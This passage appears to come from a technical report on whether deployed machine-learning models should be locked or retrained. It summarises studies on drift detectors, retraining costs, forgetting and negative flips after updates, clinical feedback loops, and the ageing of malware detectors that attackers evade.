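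Gower-Winter and colleagues also reject a common argument for drift detectors, which is that models that use them predict better. An alarm makes the model retrain on recent data, which often helps whether or not the alarm was right. In earlier benchmarks, detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

To see how much detectors add, they compared many methods on 11 streams of real data. Three were ordinary random forests without a detector. One, the static forest, trained only on the first 100 examples. The other two retrained at regular intervals, one on only the latest batch and the other on all past data. A batch held between 50 and 5,000 examples, depending on the stream. The table gives the percentage accuracy on six of the streams.

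| Stream | Static forest | Retrained on latest batch | Retrained on all past data | Always guessing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 57.4 |
| Insects, gradual change | 19.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| Insects, abrupt change | 55.8 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 17.7 |
| Yoga | 60.0 | 62.9 | 79.0 | 52.0 |
| Weather | 72.8 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| Ozone | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 92.3 |

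The static forest was trained on only 100 examples, while the electricity stream alone has 45,312, so its losses on the electricity and insect data may not be due to locking alone. The two retrained forests help to separate the effect of age from the effect of sample size. On Yoga, 50 recent examples gave an accuracy only 2.9 points higher than 100 old ones, while training on all past data gave a gain of 19 points, so the static forest there mainly lacked data. On Electricity, 50 recent examples beat 100 old ones by 19.3 points, and adding the older data made the forest worse, so recency clearly mattered.

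Some of that gain may come from unusually fresh labels. Repeating the last label scored 84.8% on Electricity, better than all three forests, because successive labels there tend to be the same. An owner whose labels arrive weeks later cannot use this pattern.

On Ozone, the static forest lost no accuracy, but its accuracy only matched that of always guessing the most common class. Its Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.0.

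Training on all past data beat training on only the latest batch on eight of the 11 streams. The exceptions were Electricity and the two insect streams. This agrees with the window formula, in which short windows help only when drift is fast. However, each batch had only 50 examples, which put the short window at a disadvantage on many streams.

The adaptive random forest had the best median rank, but a similar online forest without a drift detector was close behind. Both could learn from each label as soon as it arrived. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made them wait for the same update times as the ordinary forests, at least one of the two retrained ordinary forests beat them on every stream. The type of model often mattered more than whether it used a drift detector.

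### Schedules and alarms on a limited budget

Retraining carried no penalty in that comparison, so using an alarm to prevent an unnecessary retrain had no benefit. Dasari compared four policies, each with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains per stream: a fixed schedule, an alarm when the recent error rate passed a threshold, an alarm from ADWIN, and no retraining. The study's 3,933 runs also included a deployment delay, during which the old version stayed in service. In the main experiments, the new version replaced it 11, 105 or 520 examples after retraining began.

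Dasari tested each policy on a model that also updated incrementally after every example, and on one that stayed frozen between retrains. The table shows percentage accuracy on artificial data after the drift began.

| Model and type of drift | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental updates, all types | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Frozen, abrupt drift | 70.3 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 48.9 |
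| Frozen, gradual drift | 71.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 50.1 |
| Frozen, recurring drift | 56.0 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 52.5 |

When the model in service was updated incrementally, the choice of retraining policy made no practically important difference in any of 54 comparisons, even when Dasari raised the delay to 2,050 examples. The model had usually adapted by the time a retrained version was ready.

For the frozen model, the schedule beat both alarms by 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Alarms did better only under recurring drift, where a fixed schedule matches the changes only by chance. Their advantage there was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

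The alarms did worse mainly because they used their retraining budget badly. With the shortest delay, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Under abrupt drift, a longer delay raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy could not start another retrain while one was under way and so still had retrains left when the drift came.

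Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Dasari chose the threshold to allow at most one false alarm before the drift. The average of 11.7 retrains before the drift suggests that the threshold did not work as intended outside the calibration runs. The drift also always began halfway through the artificial streams, which suits a schedule of evenly spaced retrains.

Scheduled retraining also did best on real data, but incremental updates added less in one case. In predicting loan defaults, a model retrained on a schedule and frozen in between reached 70.4%, while one that updated after every example and never retrained reached 71.5%. On network-intrusion data, a frozen model that never retrained fell to 28.7%, worse than guessing between two classes. Dasari had added artificial drift to the real changes, which probably explains much of that fall.

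Dasari also chose datasets in which drift reduced accuracy. The fraud dataset described earlier failed this screening because its inputs changed without reliably reducing accuracy, and two other candidates failed for other reasons. The experiments therefore address how to allocate retrains when a model is getting worse, but they don't measure how often models get worse. All of them used a linear classifier and assumed that the label arrived immediately after each prediction. A deep network may respond differently to single-example updates, and a hospital that waits 30 days for a label cannot update its model immediately after each patient.

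Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining with labels that arrived 800 examples late. They used eight real streams and five they made by altering real ones. They counted each retrain as ρ prediction errors instead of limiting the number of retrains. When a retrain counted as one error, retraining every 2,700 examples had the best average rank of six policies, with ADWIN alarms second. At 100 errors, ADWIN alarms ranked slightly ahead of the schedule. At 200, the schedule fell to fifth, but the differences between policies were no longer statistically significant.

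Retraining may help much less when labels arrive late. On the same electricity data where Gower-Winter and colleagues found a gap of 19 points, Sadeghian and colleagues retrained with delayed labels and improved accuracy by less than two points. Sadeghian and colleagues also used a different type of model and retrained less often, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. On insect data with gradual change, retraining still improved accuracy by almost 18 points.

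### Approval time as a deployment delay

Dasari's experiments also show how a delay can reduce the number of retrains. The system was due to retrain every 500 examples, or 20 times over 10,000 examples. When training and deploying a model took as long as 520 examples took to arrive, the next retrain came due before the last had finished and the system skipped it, so only about ten of the 20 took place.

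A regulator's review has the same effect if a maker can have only one version under review at a time. Suppose the maker plans a new version every three months and approval takes four. The second version comes due while the first is still under review, so the maker skips it and starts a new version only every six months. Each version's training data are four months old when it reaches patients and ten months old when its successor arrives, compared with zero and three months without the review. Incremental updates avoid this delay only if each one doesn't need its own approval.

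Testing a new version in use also takes time. In Sadeghian and colleagues' system, a retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, with the old version kept in reserve. Collecting labels for retraining takes about 2,690 examples and the two trial stages take another 3,700, so a full cycle takes about 6,390. On the electricity stream, a detector found changes about every 1,700 examples, so each new version was likely to be out of date before its trial ended. On an insect stream with abrupt changes at least 25,497 examples apart, the cycle could finish well before the next change, and the system did better than one that released each retrained model immediately.

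When the scoring counted each retrain as one error, removing the trial stages improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. The trials had rejected or delayed many versions that would have helped. This scoring counts all errors equally, so preventing a rare but dangerous failure barely improves the score, even though that is the main reason a hospital would want a trial.

### What a retrain has to save

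A drift alarm indicates that something has changed, but the owner also needs to know whether a new version would save more than it costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over T periods as

C = eN × (α × n + Σ_t error rate in period t)

where n is the number of retrains, N the number of predictions per period and e the cost of one error. The ratio α is c/(eN), with c the cost of a retrain. It compares the cost of a retrain with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

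Suppose a new version of a hospital's model costs $200,000 to train, test and get approved. Each error costs $50, and the model makes 10,000 predictions a quarter. Then α is 200,000/500,000, or 0.4. The new version pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points for four quarters, or by 5 points for eight. If the only cost were $5,000 of computing, α would be 0.01, and lowering the error rate by 1 point for one quarter would be enough. Testing and approval can therefore matter far more than computing in deciding how often to retrain.

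Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that the error rate can change, on the same data, when the model is trained one period later. After r retrains in T periods, at most T − r periods remain for another one to exploit. The next version can be newer by at most that many periods and serve for at most that many, so it can save no more than L × (T − r)². If this is less than α, the retrain is not worth its cost. The best number of retrains r* therefore satisfies

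r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

For the hospital, an L of 0.02 allows at most three retrains when α is 0.4 and the horizon is eight quarters. An L of 0.005 makes the right-hand side negative, so the hospital should keep the model locked for the whole two years. The limit is cautious. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α exceeded 0.96, although the best schedule chosen with hindsight stopped retraining at an α of about 0.5.

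Regol and colleagues fit a simple regression to the past error rates of older models and use it to forecast the error rates of the current model and future versions. Their method retrains if a pessimistic estimate of the total cost, the 95th percentile, is lower with a new version than without one. On a series of electricity data with the retraining cost α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average, for a total cost of 2.24. The total cost was 1.93 for the best schedule in hindsight and 2.39 for the better of two ADWIN settings. With α at 0.9, the method almost never retrained, and its total cost was 2.69, close to the hindsight minimum of 2.68. ADWIN retrained about once regardless of α, which raised its total cost to at least 3.27. Averaged over a range of α values, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

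Other researchers have included the cost of retraining in the decision. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) estimates how many extra errors an outdated model makes on current cases and weighs them against that cost. On real datasets, one version of this method was about as accurate as DDM and ADWIN with fewer retrains. Regol and colleagues object that it assumes an almost stable distribution, an assumption that drift breaks. *RCCDA* (2025) treats the budget as a hard constraint and gives an updating rule that provably stays within it, though errors in an estimate the rule relies on can make it perform worse.

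The price, α, does not have to be exact. In a test on one dataset, Regol and colleagues found that the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off, and that setting α too high did more harm than setting it too low.

A wrong estimate of how long the benefit will last can do much more harm. Sadeghian and colleagues expressed the burden of a retrain as a number of errors. They tried a simple rule that retrains when the loss in accuracy, multiplied by the number of cases the new version is expected to serve, is at least that number. They set the expected number of cases to the average interval between drift alarms, with a minimum of 2,700. With the burden set at 1,000 errors and the expected cases at that minimum, the rule waits until accuracy has fallen by 37 percentage points. On a stream of forest-cover data it almost stopped retraining, and accuracy fell to 42.5%, barely better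 than the 41% of a model that never retrained. Retraining every 2,700 examples had prevented roughly 720 errors per retrain on the same stream, so retraining less often, but not abandoning it, could well have been worthwhile even with a burden of 1,000 errors.

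## What can go wrong when a model is updated?

An update can do harm that doesn't show up in the average error rate, on which the cost calculations above depend. A retrained model may make fewer errors overall but still fail patients whom the old version served well. It may also have learned from outcomes that the old version helped cause. Both can happen without anyone tampering with the training data.

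### Learning a new hospital and losing the old one

Makers of AI medical devices rarely report retraining them. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified 416 distinct AI devices in the FDA's public records up to July 2023. Makers had reported updates to 101 of them, most often to add a prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. They reported retraining only six of the 416 on new data. The true number may be higher, because makers reported changes to the models in more than 20 other devices without explaining them. The records indicate how much data the maker added for only three of the six.

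Such records cannot show how retraining affects performance, so Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with chest X-rays from three US hospitals: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They trained a model at each hospital to detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Each model averaged the predictions of five networks that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained each model further on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals and measured its AUC at both hospitals. The last column of the table gives the AUC that a model trained only at the second hospital achieved at the first.

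| First hospital, then second | AUC at second, before and after retraining | AUC at first, before and after retraining | Model trained only at second, tested at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Beth Israel | 0.830, 0.867 | 0.853, 0.688 | 0.799 |
| Stanford, NIH | 0.823, 0.835 | 0.853, 0.632 | 0.727 |
| Beth Israel, Stanford | 0.799, 0.821 | 0.878, 0.717 | 0.830 |
| Beth Israel, NIH | 0.782, 0.850 | 0.878, 0.610 | 0.645 |
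| NIH, Stanford | 0.727, 0.809 | 0.835, 0.739 | 0.823 |
| NIH, Beth Israel | 0.645, 0.883 | 0.835, 0.691 | 0.782 |

Retraining raised the AUC at the second hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the first by 0.176. This kind of drop in performance on earlier data is called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the new images, and nothing in the procedure keeps the loss on the old ones low.

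Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. In all six cases, the retrained model did worse at the first hospital than a model that had never been trained on that hospital's images. If forgetting were the only problem, the two models should have done about equally well there. Perhaps 5,000 images were too few for so many training steps, and the networks came to rely on peculiarities of the second hospital's images.

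Wu and colleagues used the simplest method, in which every parameter could change and the settings stayed the same throughout. They point out that freezing part of the network or mixing the training data could change the result. Mixing in old images means minimising

loss on new images + λ × loss on old images

where λ sets the importance of the old ones. This requires access to the original images, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. Another method penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old predictions, so it can work without the images. A careful maker would therefore probably lose less than 0.176, but would have to test the new version at the old hospitals to find out.

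### One model for each site?

Wu and colleagues suggest that regulators let makers deploy and validate several site-specific models as a single device. In their experiment, Stanford could have kept its original model (0.853) while the other two hospitals used retrained copies (0.867 and 0.835). This would have avoided lowering performance at one hospital to improve it at another.

If each customer has a separate copy of the model, each copy needs its own test. A maker with 200 customers that tests each copy on 1,000 different labelled images needs 200,000 labelled images. A small hospital may see too few cases of pneumothorax to supply a useful test set, let alone a training set. A local copy retrained only on data from recent months can still lose what it learned from earlier seasons.

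*All models are local* (2023), a position paper, argues for replacing external validation with recurrent local validation. A hospital could do this with a shared model without necessarily retraining it. The results in the table support deciding case by case whether to retrain. The NIH model badly needed retraining before use at Beth Israel, but retraining the Stanford model for the NIH raised its AUC by only 0.012, which was not statistically significant.

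### Correct answers that become wrong

Updates can also break individual cases at a single hospital. Suppose the old version errs on 10 of 100 cases and the new one on 8, and 5 of these errors are the same. The update has fixed 5 cases and broken 3:

new errors = old errors − fixed cases + broken cases = 10 − 5 + 3 = 8

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 100 patients from 90% to 92%, but the new version gets three patients wrong that the old version got right. Each of these new errors is a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is 3% of all cases. Some researchers divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 3 out of 90, or 3.3%.

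The two accuracy figures do not determine the number of flips. If the old version had also made all 8 of the new version's errors, there would be no flips. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, there would be about 7 on average (8% of the 90 cases that the old version got right). Some flips may come from the randomness of training rather than from the new data. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, networks that differed only in their random seeds had AUCs up to 0.056 apart.

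Negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025). When a model that distinguishes three skin diseases is updated to recognise a fourth, for example, the margins between the classes narrow. A slight shift in a boundary can then change even predictions that used to be confident.

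*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reduces flips by changing the training objective:

total loss = usual loss + λ × Σ_i w_i × (distance between new and old outputs on case i)

In the main version described in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* (2024), the weight w_i is α for every case, plus an extra β if the old model got the case right. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from a correct old answer is six times the penalty for departing equally far from a wrong one. Any α above zero also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes. A large λ may therefore prevent flips while reducing the improvement that the owner wanted.

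Other methods average several models or, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes, train the new one under an explicit limit on its negative flip rate. The maker can also blend the two sets of parameters:

θ = (1 − w) × θ_old + w × θ_new

Here w = 0 gives the old version and w = 1 the new one. A customer who replaces one supplier's component with another's usually has none of these options. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies this situation in search systems, where an independently trained component can produce better results on average but worse ones for particular queries.

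A customer who still has the old version could run both and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether those cases could be identified. They compared language models before and after five updates within the same model families, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of programming tasks, each new version still failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that the old version had solved.

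On multiple-choice questions, the new version's low confidence was a weak sign of a flip, meaning a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. On the main benchmark, its AUC for identifying flips was only 0.59 to 0.63 over all questions, presumably because the new version is also unsure about many questions that the old one got wrong. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly, but a customer does not know in advance which questions those are. Other signals worked better for code, but none worked best everywhere. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version also discarded correct new answers. Of three trials that Sheng and Lu discuss, only one clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 points.

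### Users who trusted the old version

Experienced users can compensate for a model's errors if they know where to expect them. In the 100-case example, suppose the old version's 10 errors were all in patients with kidney disease, and a doctor had learned to check those patients herself. If she caught every error, she and the model together got all 100 cases right. After the update, she still catches the 5 errors that remain among those patients, but misses the 3 new ones in other patients. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the pair's accuracy has fallen from 100% to 97%.

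*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect on people who worked with a model for 150 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the model, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate. The team's performance improved if the new version was compatible with what users had learned, and fell if it made errors where they had come to trust the old one. Performance stabilised as users adjusted. A doctor who sees two alarms a month would need far longer to adjust than a volunteer who sees one every few seconds.

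The team's remedy is to train the new version with a heavier penalty for mistakes that the old one did not make. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that this creates a trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, and tries to improve that trade-off by fitting the penalty to each user. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) extends the idea to models that rank patients by risk, where a "new mistake" needs a different definition, such as a pair of patients whom only the old version put in the right order.

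Forbidding negative flips altogether would be a mistake, because it would have blocked the update in the example, which fixed more cases than it broke. Which cases break matters more than how many. If the 5 fixed cases were false alarms and the 3 broken ones are missed infections, the hospital should probably keep the old version. A maker can check this before release by running both versions on the same test set and having a specialist read every case where they disagree.

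### When treatment changes the training data

A model that works well can distort the data used to train its successor. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. Doctors respond to the flags with extra treatment, which prevents 45 of those 60 from deteriorating, so the records show only 15 who deteriorated. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk for such patients at 15%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the new version will not flag the next 100 similar patients. Without the extra treatment, 60 of them will deteriorate, and the following version will estimate the risk at 60%.

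Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this a model becoming a "victim of its own success". The old version predicted 60% and the hospital observed 15%, so a drift detector would raise an alarm and the model's owner might conclude that it had stopped working. But the model itself caused the change in P(Y|X), so retraining would be the wrong response. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining may remove useful signals from the model.

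Whether the predictions ever settle depends on how strongly people respond to them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a case in which the average outcome is a stable part s, which the model does not affect, plus β times the current prediction f_t. Retraining by least squares then gives

f_{t+1} = s + β × f_t

In the hospital example, s is 0.60. If the number of patients saved is proportional to the predicted risk, β is −0.75, because treatment based on a prediction of 0.60 saves 45 of every 100 patients. Successive versions predict 60%, 15%, 49%, 23% and 42%, and eventually settle at 0.60/1.75, or 34%. Repeated retraining has then made the model well calibrated, because 34 of every 100 patients do deteriorate, but the treatment saves only 26 instead of 45.

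The predictions settle only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions, of size δ, widens this range:

f_{t+1} = (s + β × f_t) / (1 + δ), which settles if |β| < 1 + δ

Hardt's example is a video service that predicts how long people will watch, where the main need is to stop popular predictions from reinforcing themselves. The penalty suits a hospital less well because it lowers every predicted risk.

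Another of Hardt's results may be more useful here. Three successive versions are enough to work out the response and the untreated risk. Without a penalty,

β = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ − f₀) = (0.4875 − 0.15) / (0.15 − 0.60) = −0.75

and s = f₁ − β × f₀ = 0.60. This works only if doctors respond in the same way throughout and nothing else changes. An owner usually retrains because something else has changed, and Hardt shows that the simple formula then fails.

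### Predictions that make themselves come true

Feedback can also confirm a wrong prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several such deaths, a retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital will not find out because it does not offer them the treatment.

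A detector that tracks errors will not raise an alarm in this case, because the predictions keep coming true. Locking the model does not solve the problem either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a single deployment, without retraining, can harm patients while the model stays accurate. It also finds that a model may rank patients less well after deployment because it is helping them.

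Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's label to "died", as if doctors had stopped trying to cure the patient. The first version wrongly flagged 20% of the survivors. In one test of a logistic regression, this share kept rising with each update while the AUC stayed stable, because the model still ranked patients by risk in roughly the same order even as more of them crossed the alarm threshold.

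The simulation also compared models that predicted deaths from 1998 to 2019. A random forest trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did much worse than one refitted every year on correct labels, but better than one refitted every year on the altered labels. Refitting only on the previous year's data was among the worst strategies, while keeping the original training data slowed the damage. Short windows help when drift is fast, but they are therefore risky when the model has influenced the newest labels most.

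Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Of every 1,000 patients, the first version would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 survivors. If doctors always followed it, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would surely notice. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

### What a small amount of success can do

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tested milder assumptions with data on 130,000 patients. In one simulation, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted. After one retrain, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms per 1,000 survivors rose from 560 to 730. In the later journal version, specificity fell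 by a relative 9% to 39% after one retrain, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

This is a large effect for so few prevented deaths, and raising the share to 50% did not make it proportionally larger. Averaged over all retrains, specificity was 0.60 with no influence on care, 0.48 at the 5% rate and 0.41 at the 50% rate. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared would die of neglect, which may explain part of the loss. If 10% of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, the model prevents four or five deaths at the 5% rate, and neglect adds about four. Those four patients looked healthy, so a new version that must catch 90% of deaths may have to flag many more people who look like them.

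A locked model can also damage the training data for other models. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. Some patients survived because doctors had prevented their kidney injuries, although their early test results looked dangerous. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. This could happen even if the new model's owner made no mistakes and the kidney injury model never changed.

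### Recording treatment or holding out a group

To separate a patient's risk from the effect of treatment, an owner needs to know which predictions doctors acted on. Hospitals often do not record this, and Vaid and colleagues recommend that they start immediately. The simplest use of such records is to leave the affected patients out of the next training set. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient whom the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, removing patients whom doctors had treated because of a prediction did not fully restore specificity. The reason may be that neglect caused some of the loss, since neglected patients were never flagged and so were not removed. Dropping flagged patients also removes most of the severe cases, which the next version needs to learn from.

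Another option is to add treatment to the inputs, so that the model estimates one risk with treatment and another without it. Vaid and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on the extra input and then did worse on new patients. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the records also contain no similar untreated patients to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues favour methods from causal inference that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. These methods work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they require the assumption that the data include everything that influenced the doctor's decision.

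The same difficulty affects monitoring. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the simple approach of checking the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes it has not altered. But most of these patients will have low predicted risks, so the check gives little information about the people for whom the model matters most.

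A hold-out group avoids many of these assumptions. The hospital chooses some patients at random, does not show their scores to doctors, and uses their outcomes to train the next version. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs up-to-date data on care without the model, which a hold-out group supplies. But these patients miss whatever benefit the model brings. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the hold-out group would need about 92 flagged patients to estimate the untreated risk of 60% to within 10 percentage points. About 41 of them would deteriorate when treatment could have prevented it.

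Owners of established models face this choice now. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, when Scotland's health service prepared the fourth version of SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency admission to hospital, family doctors could already see the third version and might have acted on it. Withholding a score that doctors rely on is hard to justify, but withholding one is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the model helps, because the hold-out group can then serve as the control group in a trial. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or units, although such trials are expensive and may take years. A health system that introduces a model one hospital at a time, in random order, gets a comparison group at little extra cost, but its data on care without the model start to go out of date as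 soon as the last hospital joins.

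## How do attackers change the choice between locking and updating?

Malware writers, spammers and fraudsters deliberately change a model's future data, unlike doctors, who change it unintentionally by acting on its predictions. These attackers want the model to be wrong about their own files, emails or payments. They can study a locked model until they find something that gets past it. If the model learns from field data instead, they can supply some of that data.

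### Drift aimed at the model

Malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm, according to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection. Locking a detector makes this easier because its output for a given file stays the same. This consistency lets an investigator reproduce the model's output after an accident, but it also lets an attacker rely on a successful test. A file that gets past one copy will get past every identical copy until the owner releases a new version.

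Attackers often cause concept drift in the narrow sense. If malware writers copy the permissions and program calls of harmless apps often enough, that profile becomes a sign of malware.

The test before release is also less informative when there are attackers, because it estimates R_t(f) on a sample of past cases, whereas an attacker chooses new cases after studying f. Even if a detector catches 99% of sampled malware, an attacker who finds a program it misses can send that program to a million phones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on machine learning as a worst case of deliberately induced concept drift.

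### How shuffled dates hid the ageing of detectors

Pendlebury and colleagues wanted to know whether Android malware detection was as close to solved as published scores of up to 0.99 suggested. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper TESSERACT retested two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers had usually shuffled apps of all dates before splitting them into training and test sets, so a model could be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so a shuffled training set probably contains relatives of most malware in the test set. A deployed detector, however,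 has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

The Android malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 on data shuffled without regard to date. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Most of the errors were missed malware. Averaged over the 24 months, DREBIN caught 48% of malicious apps and MaMaDroid caught 20%.

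An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide this decline, even when the test apps are newer than the training apps. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96. But a rule that calls every app malicious would score about 0.95 on such data, since its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1.

The experiment does not separate deliberate evasion from ordinary change. Android and the habits of honest developers also change, so some of the loss would probably have occurred even if nobody had tried to evade these detectors.

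### Detectors over a decade

Two newer benchmarks cover apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million apps and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859 apps and trained on those from 2013 alone. It also tested two published methods of adapting a detector, one by Chen and colleagues and one by the developers of CADE, with 400 newly labelled apps a month. The table gives F1 in percent for detectors that use features of an app's code and its list of permissions. LightGBM is a common method that combines many decision trees.

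| Detector | Soon after training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, locked LightGBM | 97 | 59 | 47 |
| McNdroid, locked LightGBM | 92 | 40 | 36 |
| McNdroid, adapted by Chen's method | 96 | 87 | 71 |
| McNdroid, adapted by CADE | 92 | 52 | 21 |

New labels don't guarantee improvement. With the same number of labels, one method prevented much of the loss, while the other ended up performing worse than every locked detector that used the same features.

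The decline was also uneven. Haque and colleagues found that scores recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022. On an older collection of apps, the same type of model fell from 86% to 67% within about a year and then stayed near 68%. Both benchmarks contain a larger share of malware than phones do, which affects F1.

The share of malware missed is probably the better guide because it does not depend directly on that balance. In LAMDA, it rose from under 2% to 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025, while false alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time, but Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware had. Both findings would make sense if the locked detectors treated most unfamiliar apps as harmless. Changes in harmless apps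 would then cause few alarms, while new malware would go undetected. An owner who watched only for a surge in alarms would have missed the decline in detection.

### Evasive files are harder than new ones

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on deliberate evasion. The researchers trained a malware detector on 52 weeks of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files that first appeared in the following 12 weeks. Its AUC was 0.997, so three months of ordinary drift did little harm.

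One test set contained 6,315 evasive malicious files, which about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. Performance on rare malware was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. It was 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.90 on malware from families absent from the training data, and 0.57 on the evasive files.

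The rarity of malicious files cannot explain the gap between the last two figures, because they made up a larger share of the evasive test (2%) than of the new-family test (less than 1%). The files' age is also an unlikely explanation, because the evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the 52 that supplied the training data. Retraining more often on newer files might therefore do little to catch evasive ones.

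### The price of fresh labels

A detector's owner needs experts to label new files before retraining on them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 objects a day by hand. They tested monthly retraining with different numbers of newly labelled apps, choosing the apps the model was least certain about. The table adds how long the labelling would take at 80 apps a day.

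| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 24 months | Days of labelling | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (locked) | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps brought more than half of DREBIN's possible improvement. Labelling all of them was hardly better than labelling a quarter, and would have taken longer than the two years in which the apps appeared.

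An owner can also keep the model locked and set uncertain apps aside for inspection. Setting them aside raised DREBIN's F1 to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps to inspect, while MaMaDroid's F1 fell to 0.28. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

### Teaching a model the wrong thing

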